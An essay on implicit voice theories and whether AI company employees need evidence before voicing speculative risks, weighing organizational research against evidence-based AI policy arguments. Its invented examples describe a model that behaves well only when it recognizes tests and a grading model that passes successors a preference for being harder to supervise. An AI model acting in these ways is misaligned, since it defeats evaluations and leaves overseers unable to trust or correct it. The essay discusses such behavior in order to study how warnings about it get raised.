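# Implicit voice theories and the evidence employees think they need before raising speculative AI risks

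## Five unspoken rules about speaking up at work

Implicit voice theories are beliefs people take for granted about when and why speaking up at work is risky or improper. Examples include "bring solid data first" and "never challenge the boss in public." In organizational behavior research, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used the term in *Implicit Voice Theories* to explain why employees keep even helpful suggestions to themselves.

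These beliefs matter for AI safety because nobody can yet demonstrate some of the dangers that worry people inside AI companies. An employee who believes they need data before speaking up would have none, and so may stay quiet. No study appears to have measured these beliefs inside an AI developer, so applying them to AI is for now an inference from other workplaces.

The research began when a high-technology company invited Detert and Edmondson to find out why its staff held back from speaking up. In *The importance of psychological safety*, an article for HR Magazine, Edmondson recalls that they worked through thousands of pages of transcripts from interviews with more than 230 employees, at every level and in every region, about times when they had spoken up to someone more senior and times when they had not. The researchers expected people to be reluctant to pass on bad news, but were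 surprised that they also withheld ideas for improving the work, which a manager would presumably be glad to have. They traced both habits to a small set of shared beliefs about authority.

### Silence is different from having nothing to say

Voice means raising a work-related idea, question or concern with someone who could act on it. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, calls it upward voice when the listener holds a higher position, which is the usual case in this research. An email counts as voice, but complaining to a friend outside the company doesn't, because the friend can't do anything about the problem.

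Silence means knowingly withholding an idea or concern. This is narrower than the absence of voice because, as Knoll, Neves and colleagues point out in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, a person who says nothing may have nothing to say. Suppose a hospital manager presents a new system for ordering drugs to six colleagues and asks whether anyone sees a problem, and nobody speaks. Four of them see no problem. The fifth thinks the system will lose orders placed at weekends and decides not to mention it. The sixth thinks the same but plans to write to the manager that afternoon. Only the fifth is silent in the researchers' sense, but the manager can't tell this from how the six behave in the meeting.

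Researchers face the same difficulty as the manager. *Walking the Plank*, a study of whether people speak up about a hazard, concluded that it could not identify silence without first establishing whether each participant was worried. It therefore sorted participants into four groups, by whether they were worried and whether they spoke up. A company that counts the concerns its staff report doesn't know how many people were worried and kept quiet, so a low count could mean that the product is safe or that the staff are afraid.

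Voice and silence are separate behaviors rather than opposites, so an employee can make suggestions every week and still withhold the one thing that troubles her most. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argue that voice depends more on whether people think they have influence, while silence depends more on whether they feel safe.

People withhold concerns for at least two reasons. Some expect speaking up to harm them, which is called fear-based or quiescent silence, and others expect it to change nothing, which is called resigned or acquiescent silence. Knoll and colleagues measured both by asking people to complete the sentence "I remained silent at work…" with endings such as a fear of negative consequences or the thought that nothing will change anyway. Neither is rare. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees of consultancies,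 banks, drug companies and other firms for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without punishment. Manager openness is how far employees think their manager welcomes what they raise and responds to it. Both are judgments about a particular team or manager. An implicit voice theory is a more general belief about bosses and workplaces, and an employee can bring it to a team that she considers safe. Detert and Edmondson treated it as a separate concept for this reason. If they are right, having a friendly, approachable manager may not be enough to get employees to speak up.

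### The five beliefs

Detert and Edmondson identified five of these beliefs and wrote four questionnaire statements for each, with which respondents agree or disagree.

One is that criticism offends whoever owns the process. A typical statement holds that people who helped to create a routine will probably take offense when others suggest changes to it. On this view no remark about a form or a procedure is ever only about the form. An employee of an office supply company told Milliken and colleagues something close to this: his predecessor was still around, about to retire, and he did not want to make him look bad. (Those interviews took place years before the list of five existed, so matching them to it is a matter of resemblance.)

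The need-for-data belief, which matters most for what follows, is that one should not speak up without solid data or a solution. One questionnaire statement reads, "Presenting underdeveloped, under-researched ideas to your group is never a good idea." Another is that to look good when speaking up, you must be able to answer every question you get. Consider a nurse who notices that two patients have fallen in the week since her ward switched to a new sedative. Two falls don't prove that the sedative is to blame, so she waits to see whether there is a pattern and says nothing to the doctor, who could have looked into it that day. The words "never" and "every" make the belief stricter than the idea that some preparation is wise, which almost anyone would accept, and the belief makes no allowance for how bad the problem might be if it were real.

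The belief that employees must not bypass the boss upward concerns what they say in front of the boss's superiors. One statement of it is that you shouldn't ask a question in front of your boss's boss unless you are sure your boss can answer it. For example, when a regional director visits a building site and asks the deputy manager how the repairs are going, the deputy glances at his manager and says they are going fine. People who hold this belief see bypassing the boss as disloyal. A woman at a financial services firm told Milliken and colleagues that she would not go above her boss because he would feel that she was "snitching on him".

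Employees may be just as careful when the only audience is the boss's own team. The rule against embarrassing the boss in public appears in the questionnaire as advice to pass ideas by the boss in private before raising them openly. For example, an analyst might notice during a budget meeting that her manager's forecast counts one contract twice, but wait to mention it until afterwards, when the group has already approved the budget. Şahin, Çankir and Serez Arslan (2021), in *Effect of Implicit Voice Theories on Employee Constructive Voice and Defensive Silence*, relay Detert and Edmondson's view that this habit denies colleagues the chance to build on the point and leaves the group to decide without it. Someone who holds this belief may still speak up, but later and in private.

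Finally, many employees believe that speaking up harms careers. One statement of this belief reads, "Pointing out problems, errors, or inefficiencies might very well result in lowered job evaluations." Similarly, a chemist at a biotechnology firm told Milliken and colleagues that you would move up if you did an acceptable job and never said anything controversial.

Knoll and colleagues say all five beliefs share the core idea that speaking up to authority is risky or will seem inappropriate. But only the belief about careers is plainly about punishment, and people who follow the other four may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson noticed this, writing in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". The deputy on the building site feels loyal, and the analyst feels tactful. The nurse who waits for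 a third fall may well feel that she is being rigorous, which makes the need-for-data belief hard to spot in any workplace that values rigor.

### How a belief can decide the matter unnoticed

Milliken and colleagues likened the decision to speak up or stay silent to a calculation of expected gains and losses, but added that frightened people remember frightening things and so overestimate the danger. Knoll and colleagues describe a second route to silence that involves hardly any calculation.

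They describe an implicit theory as an "if" joined to a "then". The "if" is a mental picture of a kind of person or situation, such as someone in authority or a meeting with senior people in it. The "then" is a script for how to behave. The whole is a theory because people use it to predict what others will do, and implicit because they no longer test it once they have learned it. When something in the room matches the picture, even poorly, the script comes to mind with little effort. This is mostly useful, since nobody could reason out every exchange in a working day from first principles. But people sometimes follow the script when they should have thought again. The nurse sees a busy senior doctor, has no firm numbers, and goes back to her round without asking herself how likely it is that the sedative caused the falls, or how much it would matter to take a minute of the doctor's time.

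People begin to learn such scripts long before they have jobs. Şahin and colleagues name the home, schools and sports teams, where children find out how parents, teachers and coaches react to being challenged. People also learn them from previous bosses. Consistent with this history, Detert and Edmondson found in the original interviews that most people who thought speaking up was dangerous had never had anything bad happen to them when they did it. Some even remembered managers who had responded warmly. A likely reason their belief persisted is that people who seldom speak up seldom collect evidence against it, and can attribute one kind reception to luck or an unusual boss.

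People keep learning at work whether to speak up, often from others' experiences. A woman in financial services told Milliken and colleagues that a coworker had already raised a matter with the boss and been rebuked. She concluded that she would get nowhere either. Knoll and colleagues suggest that groups learn in the same way. People watch how a manager responds to the first awkward remark in a meeting and discuss it over lunch. After some months they stop discussing it because everyone knows how things are done. Researchers disagree about how far a workplace can change the beliefs people bring with them. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that members of the same team were no more alike in their beliefs than would otherwise be expected, while Knoll and colleagues, studying companies in Portugal, found that they were.

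Employees are aware of these beliefs. If asked whether it is wise to correct the boss in front of others, most can state the rule. Knoll and colleagues distinguish awareness of a belief's content, which people have, from awareness of its impact, which they generally lack. The nurse could tell you that she likes to have her facts straight. But if you asked why she had not mentioned the falls, she would probably say that there were only two, as though she had assessed the danger and found it small.

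Silence is *knowingly* withholding something, but people can do this without noticing the beliefs that lead them to it. The nurse knows that she has a worry and has not passed it on, but she does not know why. A harder case is the employee who drops a half-formed worry so quickly that it never becomes a concern. By the definition above, this person is not silent, and a survey about withheld concerns would probably miss the case, although the company has still lost the warning.

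A manager's promise not to punish anyone gives employees who stay quiet after weighing that risk a reason to reconsider. It may do little for an employee who never weighed the risk and thinks it's polite to wait for better data.

### Concerns that come before the evidence

A speculative risk concern is about a possible harm that has a stated mechanism but no direct empirical demonstration yet. Suppose an AI company uses its current model to grade the answers its next model learns from. An engineer there worries that the current model slightly favors answers that would make AI systems harder for people to supervise. If so, the next model would learn that preference and pass on a stronger version when it graded its own successor. The company's tests might miss the drift because the same models help write them. The engineer can explain each step but has no example of it happening, and to look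 for one she would have to train several generations of models.

"Speculative" describes the state of the evidence. Her reasoning may still be good, and the harm may still be likely. A feeling that the new model is off would not qualify, because it comes with no mechanism. Records of a model tampering with its successor's training would not qualify either, because they would be a demonstration. If she had noticed a small, unexplained shift in the grades between two versions, she would have something in between, called an ambiguous threat. This is a warning sign that may or may not point to serious danger, seen while there is still time to act.

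How much evidence an employee needs depends on which of four decisions someone is making, and different people usually make them. Each decision has its own evidentiary bar, which is the amount of evidence a concern must have before someone takes the next step with it.

| Bar | Who applies it | What follows in the engineer's case if the concern clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing | The engineer herself | She tells her manager about the grading |
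| Hearing | Her manager | The manager takes it as a claim that might be true, and follows the argument |
| Investigating | Whoever controls staff time and computing | A small team trains test models and looks for the drift |
| Acting | Whoever can change or stop the project | The company changes how it grades, or delays the next model |

Employees who hold the need-for-data belief set their own standard for speaking up, and they may do so by mistake. For example, a director might announce that the company will not delay a release on a hunch. That may be a reasonable rule about when to act, but an employee who already believes she should bring solid data first is apt to take it as a rule about what she may mention. Neither is likely to discover the misunderstanding, because the director never learns what she left out.

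Employees can also mistake inaction for not being heard, because a promise that they can raise anything may lead them to expect action. The manager might have listened carefully, looked into the matter and found too little to go on, but employees find this hard to tell apart from being ignored. A man in the entertainment industry told Milliken and colleagues that listening comes in degrees, and asked, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?" Researchers sometimes merge being heard with being acted upon as well. Huang (2023), in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, uses a single concept for how far a workplace allows voice to be heard and acted upon.

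An employee who must present evidence before anyone will investigate may be unable to, because most evidence comes from investigations. The engineer has no test results because nobody has run the test. If the people who control the computing want to see results before they will pay for the test, she cannot satisfy them, however sound her reasoning is.

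## The case that these rules silence warnings about unproven AI risks

If employees at AI companies hold the five beliefs as firmly as employees elsewhere, their companies will hear least about the dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate. No one seems to have published this argument in full. It is an inference that combines organizational psychologists' published claims about employees with AI policy researchers' similar claims about governments and risk management.

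### The worst harms may have the least data

An employee who holds the need-for-data belief decides whether to raise a concern by asking if she has solid data, regardless of how bad the harm would be. A speculative concern fails this test by definition, whether it's about a chatbot that gives out the wrong opening hours or one that nobody can shut down.

This matters more because data is probably scarcer for large harms than for small ones. Companies have plenty of data on faults that occur every day and do modest damage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, and that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn. Nobody can cite past cases of a harm that can happen only once. The belief that employees need data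 before speaking up might therefore hold back the gravest concerns at an AI company more reliably than the trivial ones.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly argues that lawmakers who act only on existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a demographic group, because such statements are easy to spot, but the model may still make subtler associations that few people notice. The paper is about regulation, but an employee deciding what to mention in a meeting relies on much the same evidence, with the same gaps.

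### Evidence that only a voiced concern could pay for

The engineer worried about grading would be stuck if the people who control the computing wanted results before paying for a test. The belief that employees need data before speaking up can stop an employee before she even asks for resources. To get computing power or colleagues' time, she has to explain what she wants it for. That means voicing the concern, which the rule forbids until she has the data.

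Casper and colleagues describe the same circular problem in public policy. Some people oppose new AI rules because there is little evidence for them, but some of those rules would produce evidence by making companies more transparent. They argue that governments should begin with measures that help people identify and study risks. Applied to a company, this suggests that employees should need little evidence to mention a concern, since investigations usually start when someone mentions one.

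Employees can sometimes get evidence of a risk before they raise it. Some researchers have a computing allowance they can use without asking, and some worries take only an afternoon to check. Evidence can also turn up by accident. The rule that employees need evidence before speaking up is circular only when the first useful experiment needs more resources than the employee can use without approval.

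Even an employee who can gather data on her own may finish too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI changes rapidly, while evidence about new risks is often slow to emerge. By the time she has results, the company may have released the model she was worried about and begun training its successor. The report also warns that acting on limited evidence can lead to ineffective or even harmful policies, but an employee who only tells her manager about a worry commits the company to very little.

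### One manager at a time

Suppose she decides to speak anyway. She follows the rule against embarrassing the boss in public by raising her concern with her manager in private, and the rule against bypassing the boss by not taking it any higher. If he isn't persuaded, the matter usually ends there, even if he is neither hostile nor careless. He may have heard a dozen vague worries that year and seen none of them come to anything.

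When a researcher raises a concern with her manager in private, her colleagues don't learn of it, so they can't tell her that they share it. If four researchers in different teams suspect the same flaw and each tells only her own manager, each manager hears one vague worry and can reasonably set it aside. If one of them instead raised it at a meeting they all attended, the other three might say that they had wondered about it too, and a suspicion that four people reached separately is harder to dismiss than one person's.

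A manager who takes the worry seriously then has to raise it with someone more senior, and may also believe that doing so requires data. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that managers at each level have incentives to perform well and report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs. As a made-up example, if three levels of managers each passed on half of the worries they heard, one in eight would reach the top. Managers could well pass on a smaller share of worries that lack data.

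When members of a team share these beliefs, they may also stop discussing whether to speak. In an example from Knoll and colleagues, a chief executive is due to visit a team meeting. The team could prepare some challenging remarks, but nobody suggests it if everyone takes for granted that one doesn't embarrass the boss. After a while, the team may not even remember deciding to avoid such subjects. Knoll and colleagues propose this as an explanation but did not observe it, because their survey could not follow teams over time. If they are right, the four researchers could have lunch together every week without finding out that they agree.

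### A researcher who distrusts a good test result

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company suspects that its new model behaves well only during tests. In training, the model earned rewards for good behavior in settings that look like tests, with tidy instructions and no real customers. If it could tell those settings from ordinary use, it could earn the same rewards by being careful only when a setting looked like a test. Her colleagues wouldn't find the idea outlandish. The glossary of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of powerful general-purpose AI, lists a similar behavior as a form of deception: a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately performs worse.

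She has no sign that this particular model does it. The model has passed every safety test, but so would an unsafe model that recognized the tests. To tell the two apart, she would need tests so realistic that the model mistook them for ordinary use. She thinks building them would take two colleagues three weeks and more computing power than she can book herself.

She believes she shouldn't raise a worry without solid data, so she first runs a small check herself, rewriting twenty test questions to look like customer messages. The model behaves well on these too, which could mean that it is safe or that it recognized them as tests. If she firmly believes she needs solid data before speaking up, she won't tell anyone about her worry.

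Suppose she is less strict and considers asking the colleague who designed the tests, who is best placed to check her concern. But she believes that criticizing a process offends whoever owns it. She would have to tell him that two years of his work may have measured the wrong thing, and she can't think of a kind way to say it. Instead of raising the concern, she asks whether he thinks the tests are realistic, and he says they are.

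On Thursday her manager presents the test results to the people who will decide on the release. She could ask whether a model that recognized the tests would have scored differently. But that would cast doubt on his results in public, so she waits and mentions it to him the next morning. He finds it interesting and says he would be glad to see any evidence she comes across. By then the group has approved the release, and nobody will investigate her concern.

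A week later, a vice president visits the team and asks whether anything about the model worries them. The vice president could approve the three weeks of work on the spot. But the employee's manager is in the room, and an honest answer would show that he knew about her concern and didn't pass it on. She says nothing because she believes employees must not bypass the boss.

She could still write to the vice president afterwards, but the belief that speaking up harms careers now gives her a reason not to. Even if she is right, it may be years before anyone can tell, and if she is wrong, people will remember that she tried to hold up a product on a hunch.

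Any one of these beliefs could have stopped her, or at least sent the concern somewhere it would go no further.

Suppose that in the same month a colleague notices the model giving one customer another customer's address. He posts a screenshot where the whole team can see it, and the engineers fix the fault by evening. The manager would reasonably conclude that his staff speak up, and they do when they can show him the problem.

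The example shows how the beliefs could stop a warning, but not how often they do. A real researcher might hold only one or two of them, or hold them so weakly that she still asks her question on Thursday.

### Who wants AI developers to encourage speaking up

Campos and colleagues have made the fullest published case. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, and their framework adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, but that people several levels below create and observe it. They add that someone at an AI developer might discover a new risk "serendipitously". They therefore want developers to have anonymous channels for reporting problems and a speak-up culture, in which employees can raise concerns without fear. Aviation has a similar idea called "just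 culture", in which nobody retaliates against people who report problems.

The point about chance discoveries is the most relevant to speculative concerns, because someone who stumbles on a risk often has little more than an odd result and a guess about what it means. The same framework recommends open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. They would triage their findings in stages, examining each more thoroughly as its importance becomes clearer. Campos and his coauthors propose this for testers' findings, but a company could treat an employee's hunch the same way and ask for very little evidence before taking a first look.

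According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European code calls for developers to foster a healthy risk culture, for example by regularly informing employees about whistleblower protection and letting them challenge decisions internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document written as though by an AI developer, also includes promoting a healthy risk culture. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a legal reason for special protections: a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, and clearly create a risk, without breaking any law.

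Most of this is about fear and misconduct, and the researcher in the example has no misconduct to report, because her company ran every test it had promised to run. Companies' promises have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and on speak-up culture they gave Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others got 10% or less. Anthropic earned its score largely by promising staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of its safety policy and protection from retaliation. An employee could trust that promise completely and still think it improper to raise a worry without data.

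Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. A few provisions come closer to what the researcher needs, because employees can properly offer a guess when asked for one. Nvidia's framework describes interviews with engineering teams to learn about early warning signs, and xAI's mentions that the company may survey employees about where they expect AI to go.

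### Researchers are paid to have unproven ideas

The strongest objection to this case is that AI companies hire researchers to explore ideas that may turn out to be wrong. A researcher who never mentioned a hypothesis until she had solid data for it would be bad at her job. "What if the model can tell when we're testing it?" is an ordinary way to begin a project, and her manager might well give her three weeks to investigate. Perhaps the rule against speaking up without solid data restrains people in sales and accounts but hardly affects researchers.

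Research in other workplaces gives only a weak reply. Detert and Edmondson concluded from four studies that employees widely hold these beliefs, and Edmondson wrote in HR Magazine that the original interviews at the high-technology company covered every function. The interviewees presumably included technical staff, but she doesn't report whether they held the beliefs less strongly than others did.

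Researchers may also treat a hypothesis and a warning differently. A researcher who proposes an experiment offers her colleagues something interesting to work on, and they lose little if the result is negative. If she suggests that the company should perhaps not release a model yet, she is asking other people to give something up. Scientists learn to demand strong evidence before they publish a claim, and she may apply that standard to her warning without noticing that she is only asking others to look into the risk. This is conjecture, and no one appears to have tested it at an AI company.

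A psychologically safe team might make up for this. Edmondson also reports that people speak up more readily when they are confident in what they know. She cites a study of American manufacturing and service companies by Enno Siemsen and his colleagues, which found that psychological safety helped people speak up without that confidence. A researcher with a speculative concern is unsure almost by definition, so she might depend on that safety more than a colleague who has evidence such as a screenshot.

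The objection is strongest for a safety researcher who has her own computing budget and whose job is to find out whether models recognize when they are being tested. It is weaker once her hypothesis becomes a reason to delay a release. It doesn't apply to the engineers who maintain the training systems or the staff who read customers' complaints, who may notice something odd first but whose jobs don't include speculating about risks.

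## The case for expecting evidence before acting on a concern

If every engineer and support worker who noticed something odd reported it, someone would have to choose which reports to look into. Suppose a safety team has six researchers who work in pairs, and a pair needs three weeks to check one report. The team can check twelve reports in a quarter if it does nothing else, so if staff submit forty, twenty-eight go unchecked.

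### Why a careful manager asks for evidence

Evidence is the obvious way to choose which worries to act on. A worry that comes with a strange test result has some support besides the reasoning of the person who raised it. If the head of the team went by how alarming each worry sounded instead, she would reward whoever had the most vivid imagination.

She would also have no way to rank claims that nothing could refute. Suppose one researcher thinks the new model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and another thinks it hides its aims so well that no test could reveal them. The team could investigate the first claim by building more realistic tests, but no result could count against the second. If she prioritizes the second because the harm would be enormous, she has no answer to a third person who makes the equally untestable claim that delaying the model would be the greater catastrophe.

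False alarms waste time and also damage the credibility of the person who raises them. An employee whose last three warnings came to nothing will struggle to get a hearing for the fourth, which may be about a real problem.

Evidence can help people with little power too. According to SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a summary from a professional body for workplace psychologists, managers respond better to employees who have expertise, credibility and high status. Someone three months into her first job may have none of these. If she and a director disagree and neither has any data, the director will probably win, so a company that acted on hunches might end up acting on those of its senior staff. But if she has a test that anyone can rerun, her colleagues don't have to take her word for it.

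These are reasons to want evidence before investigating or acting on a concern, but they don't require anyone to keep quiet. Waiting for data could still be good advice for employees if managers think less of people who speak up without it, and psychologists have studied a similar question.

### How managers react to solutions and good reasons

*Effects of Message, Source, and Context on Evaluations of Employee Voice Behavior* (Whiting, Maynes and colleagues, 2012) reports three laboratory studies in which participants rated the performance of an employee who had spoken up. In some versions the employee recommended a solution, and in others only pointed out the problem. The researchers also varied the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, when the employee spoke up, whether the comment was framed positively or negatively, and whether the organization encouraged people to speak.

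When the comment included a solution, participants liked the employee more, thought the employee had better intentions, and found the comment more constructive. Most of the effects on performance ratings came through impressions like these. So the belief that employees should bring a solution has some basis in how people react.

The participants may have judged the employee as a co-worker would, though, rather than as a manager would. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) point out in *Voice Echoes*, a review of 238 studies of what happens after employees speak up, that the participants were students whom the researchers had told to imagine themselves as recent hires.

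Later research on managers points mostly the same way. In *To speak up effectively or often?*, Brykman and Raver (2021) defined the quality of what employees say as how well reasoned, feasible, original and useful to the organization it seems to the listener. Employees who made better suggestions got better performance ratings, regardless of how often they spoke. They also argued that speaking up frequently helps people whose suggestions are good and hurts people whose suggestions are poor. The harm from poor suggestions is another form of the credibility loss caused by false alarms.

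But Nieberle and Fladerer describe 2022 work by Burris and colleagues, who found that managers were less likely to back a message that mixed a concern with a suggestion than one that contained only concerns or only suggestions. Mixed messages took more effort to follow. This seems to contradict the laboratory studies, but the studies measured different things. Whiting and colleagues asked what people thought of the speaker, while Burris and colleagues looked at whether managers supported the idea. Perhaps proposing a solution improves the speaker's reputation but makes the warning easier to miss. Nieberle and Fladerer still advise employees to pair a concern with a reasonable suggestion, so they apparently don't consider the newer result conclusive.

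Managers may also dislike a challenge however well the employee supports it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarizes a study by Burris of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. People who challenged existing practice were more likely to get poor performance ratings, while those who spoke up in support of it got better ones. Burris then asked 45 business students and working professionals to play a manager, and they saw the challenger as less loyal and more threatening.

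NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a newer field study and experiment in which researchers found a similar pattern. Leaders felt more threatened by employees who challenged them and gave those employees less autonomy. The researchers also expected a challenge to seem less threatening from someone who often helped the leader, and the results mostly supported their predictions. If a manager feels threatened, more data may not help, and an employee who has been useful to the manager may have more success than one with a better case.

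### Is "bring solid data first" good advice?

These studies support only part of the need-for-data belief. Whiting and colleagues varied whether the employee offered a solution, and Brykman and Raver measured whether a suggestion was well reasoned and feasible. Neither study distinguished having data from having a good argument. The researcher who suspects that a model recognizes tests has no data, but she has a possible mechanism in mind and a plan for checking it. A manager might well count that as a high-quality suggestion.

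An employee can also improve her chances of winning a manager's support without data. Lam and colleagues, in *Say it as it is* (2018), ran an experiment and two field studies on whether employees should state a suggestion directly or hint at it. Managers were more likely to support direct suggestions, at least partly because directness made them easier to understand. Nieberle and Fladerer report later work in which managers were also more supportive when employees phrased a suggestion as a question. The two findings are compatible, since a question can be direct. A researcher who asks "Would this model have passed if it knew it was being tested?" raises the problem clearly without claiming more than she knows.

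A hint, by contrast, may not register as a warning. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, Burris, Detert and Romney compared the views of 7,578 employees with those of their 335 managers. Employees who thought they spoke up more than their manager thought they did got worse performance ratings. In the earlier example, the researcher asked a colleague whether he thought the tests were realistic. The colleague might remember this as small talk even if the researcher remembers it as raising the alarm.

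Waiting for data can also make a concern less welcome. In the laboratory studies, people found earlier comments more constructive. A researcher who spends two months gathering data may have a stronger case, but her manager may ask why she didn't raise the concern before the launch date was set.

Most of this research compares different ways of speaking up, whereas an employee who believes she needs data is choosing between speaking and silence. The findings on that choice are more encouraging. Nieberle and Fladerer report that most studies find managers give better performance ratings to employees who speak up. They conclude that employees should think carefully about what they say and how they say it, rather than about whether to speak.

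Researchers have studied suggestions for improvement more than warnings about harm. Managers back suggestions more readily, and the findings on warnings are mixed. The general finding that managers reward people who speak up may therefore not apply to an employee who warns that an AI release is unsafe. She may be right to prepare more carefully than someone suggesting an improvement, but that doesn't mean she should wait for proof.

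### Researchers who want AI policy tied to evidence

Several researchers have argued that governments should base AI policy on evidence. In the works discussed here, they write about public policy and research and take no position on what employees should tell their managers. But their reasons for distrusting speculation are among the best available, and a skeptical manager could use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Forecasters can sometimes work from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like this has happened before. They can also work from a theory. Scientists understand the physics of asteroid impacts, so they can estimate the risk of a huge one by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of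 how AI will develop or whether people will control it.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist at 0.38%. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed forecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

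Comparing track records is a poor way to decide whose estimate of a rare event to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred, ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and those disagreements barely affect their scores. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably who was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

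So a person can exaggerate rare dangers wildly and still have an excellent record. The head of a safety team therefore has good reason to be wary when a respected researcher says something has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, because his record on other questions is little evidence about this one. If she multiplies his 5% by a large enough harm, the result will outweigh everything else her team could do, even though the 5% may be only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty for unbelief makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists.

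Their conclusion is narrower than their title may suggest. They argue that a government must be able to justify its policies to the people whose freedom it limits, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is not enough. They don't object to companies using such forecasts and say companies may find them helpful. They also recommend policies that would do some good whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible.

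Bommasani and colleagues (2025), including Narayanan, make a broader case in a *Science* article summarized in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. They want governments to base AI policy on credible evidence and to help scientists work out where they agree. They also want policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. They treat expert disagreement about a risk, such as losing control of AI, as a reason to gather evidence faster.

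Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials tend to want randomized trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use forecasts derived from theory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts simulations, adversarial testing and lessons from history as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. By that standard, an employee could have some evidence for a speculative concern long before she could demonstrate the problem. The engineer who worries about models grading their successors might simulate the process with very small models, or find a case where a similar feedback loop went wrong in other software.

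Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this approach to one of the most speculative subjects in the field, AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. They take the possibility seriously, so they want to test claims about it and get early warnings. They plan to run regular evaluations of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They also want society to become more resilient, so that its safety doesn't depend entirely on aligning the models. Under this approach, people who predict a danger should help find measurements that would show whether it is getting closer, but no one should ignore the danger until it arrives.

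### The reply from Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues published their paper a few months before the *Science* article, in reply to an earlier piece by Bommasani and others and to several politicians and investors. Their reply depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A process rule might require developers to register large models or report on their own risk assessments. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

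They accept that weak scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which impose little burden, because of the circular problem described earlier. They list fifteen such measures, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In the earlier piece, Bommasani and others asked for a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit governments heavily, and the *Science* article recommends several measures that Casper and colleagues would call process rules. The two sides differ more in how much they suspect the people who ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues recount how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and warn that AI companies could do the same. Bommasani and colleagues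 acknowledge this history but regard it as a misuse of evidence-based policy that governments can avoid.

Governments, like employees, may run out of time while they gather evidence. The Transformer article *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* discusses a proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to start with transparency laws and use what they reveal to design stricter ones. The article objects that he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which may be too soon for governments to complete both steps. Anyone who wants evidence before acting therefore needs some idea of how long it will take to gather and how long they can wait.

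### From governments to a company meeting

The distinction between substantive and process rules applies fairly well to a company. An employee who tells her manager about a worry provides information with little disruption, much as a labeling rule does, while delaying a release is more like banning an ingredient. This supports requiring much less evidence for voicing a concern than for acting on one.

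Other parts of the argument apply less well to investigations. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of process rules practically negligible, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Investigations are a larger burden for the head of the safety team, who has forty worries to consider and time to investigate twelve. She might be able to listen to all forty in two days, but checking them all would take her team most of a year. She therefore has to ask for more than sincerity before she assigns a pair of researchers, even if it is only a clear mechanism and a test that could prove the worry wrong.

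Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is also weaker inside a company. A government that restricts AI development owes an explanation to the people who disagree but must comply. A manager who sets aside three weeks for a test compels nobody outside the company and can act on a hunch. She owes more of an explanation to the colleagues whose product she wants to delay, but they work for the same employer and can argue with her in person.

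The comparison with tobacco companies is the hardest to apply fairly. Most managers who ask for evidence are probably trying to make a good decision. But a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has some of the same incentives as an industry facing regulation, and can always ask for one more test. An employee can't know his motives, but she could ask him beforehand what result would change the plan. If he can't name one, more data is unlikely to help her.

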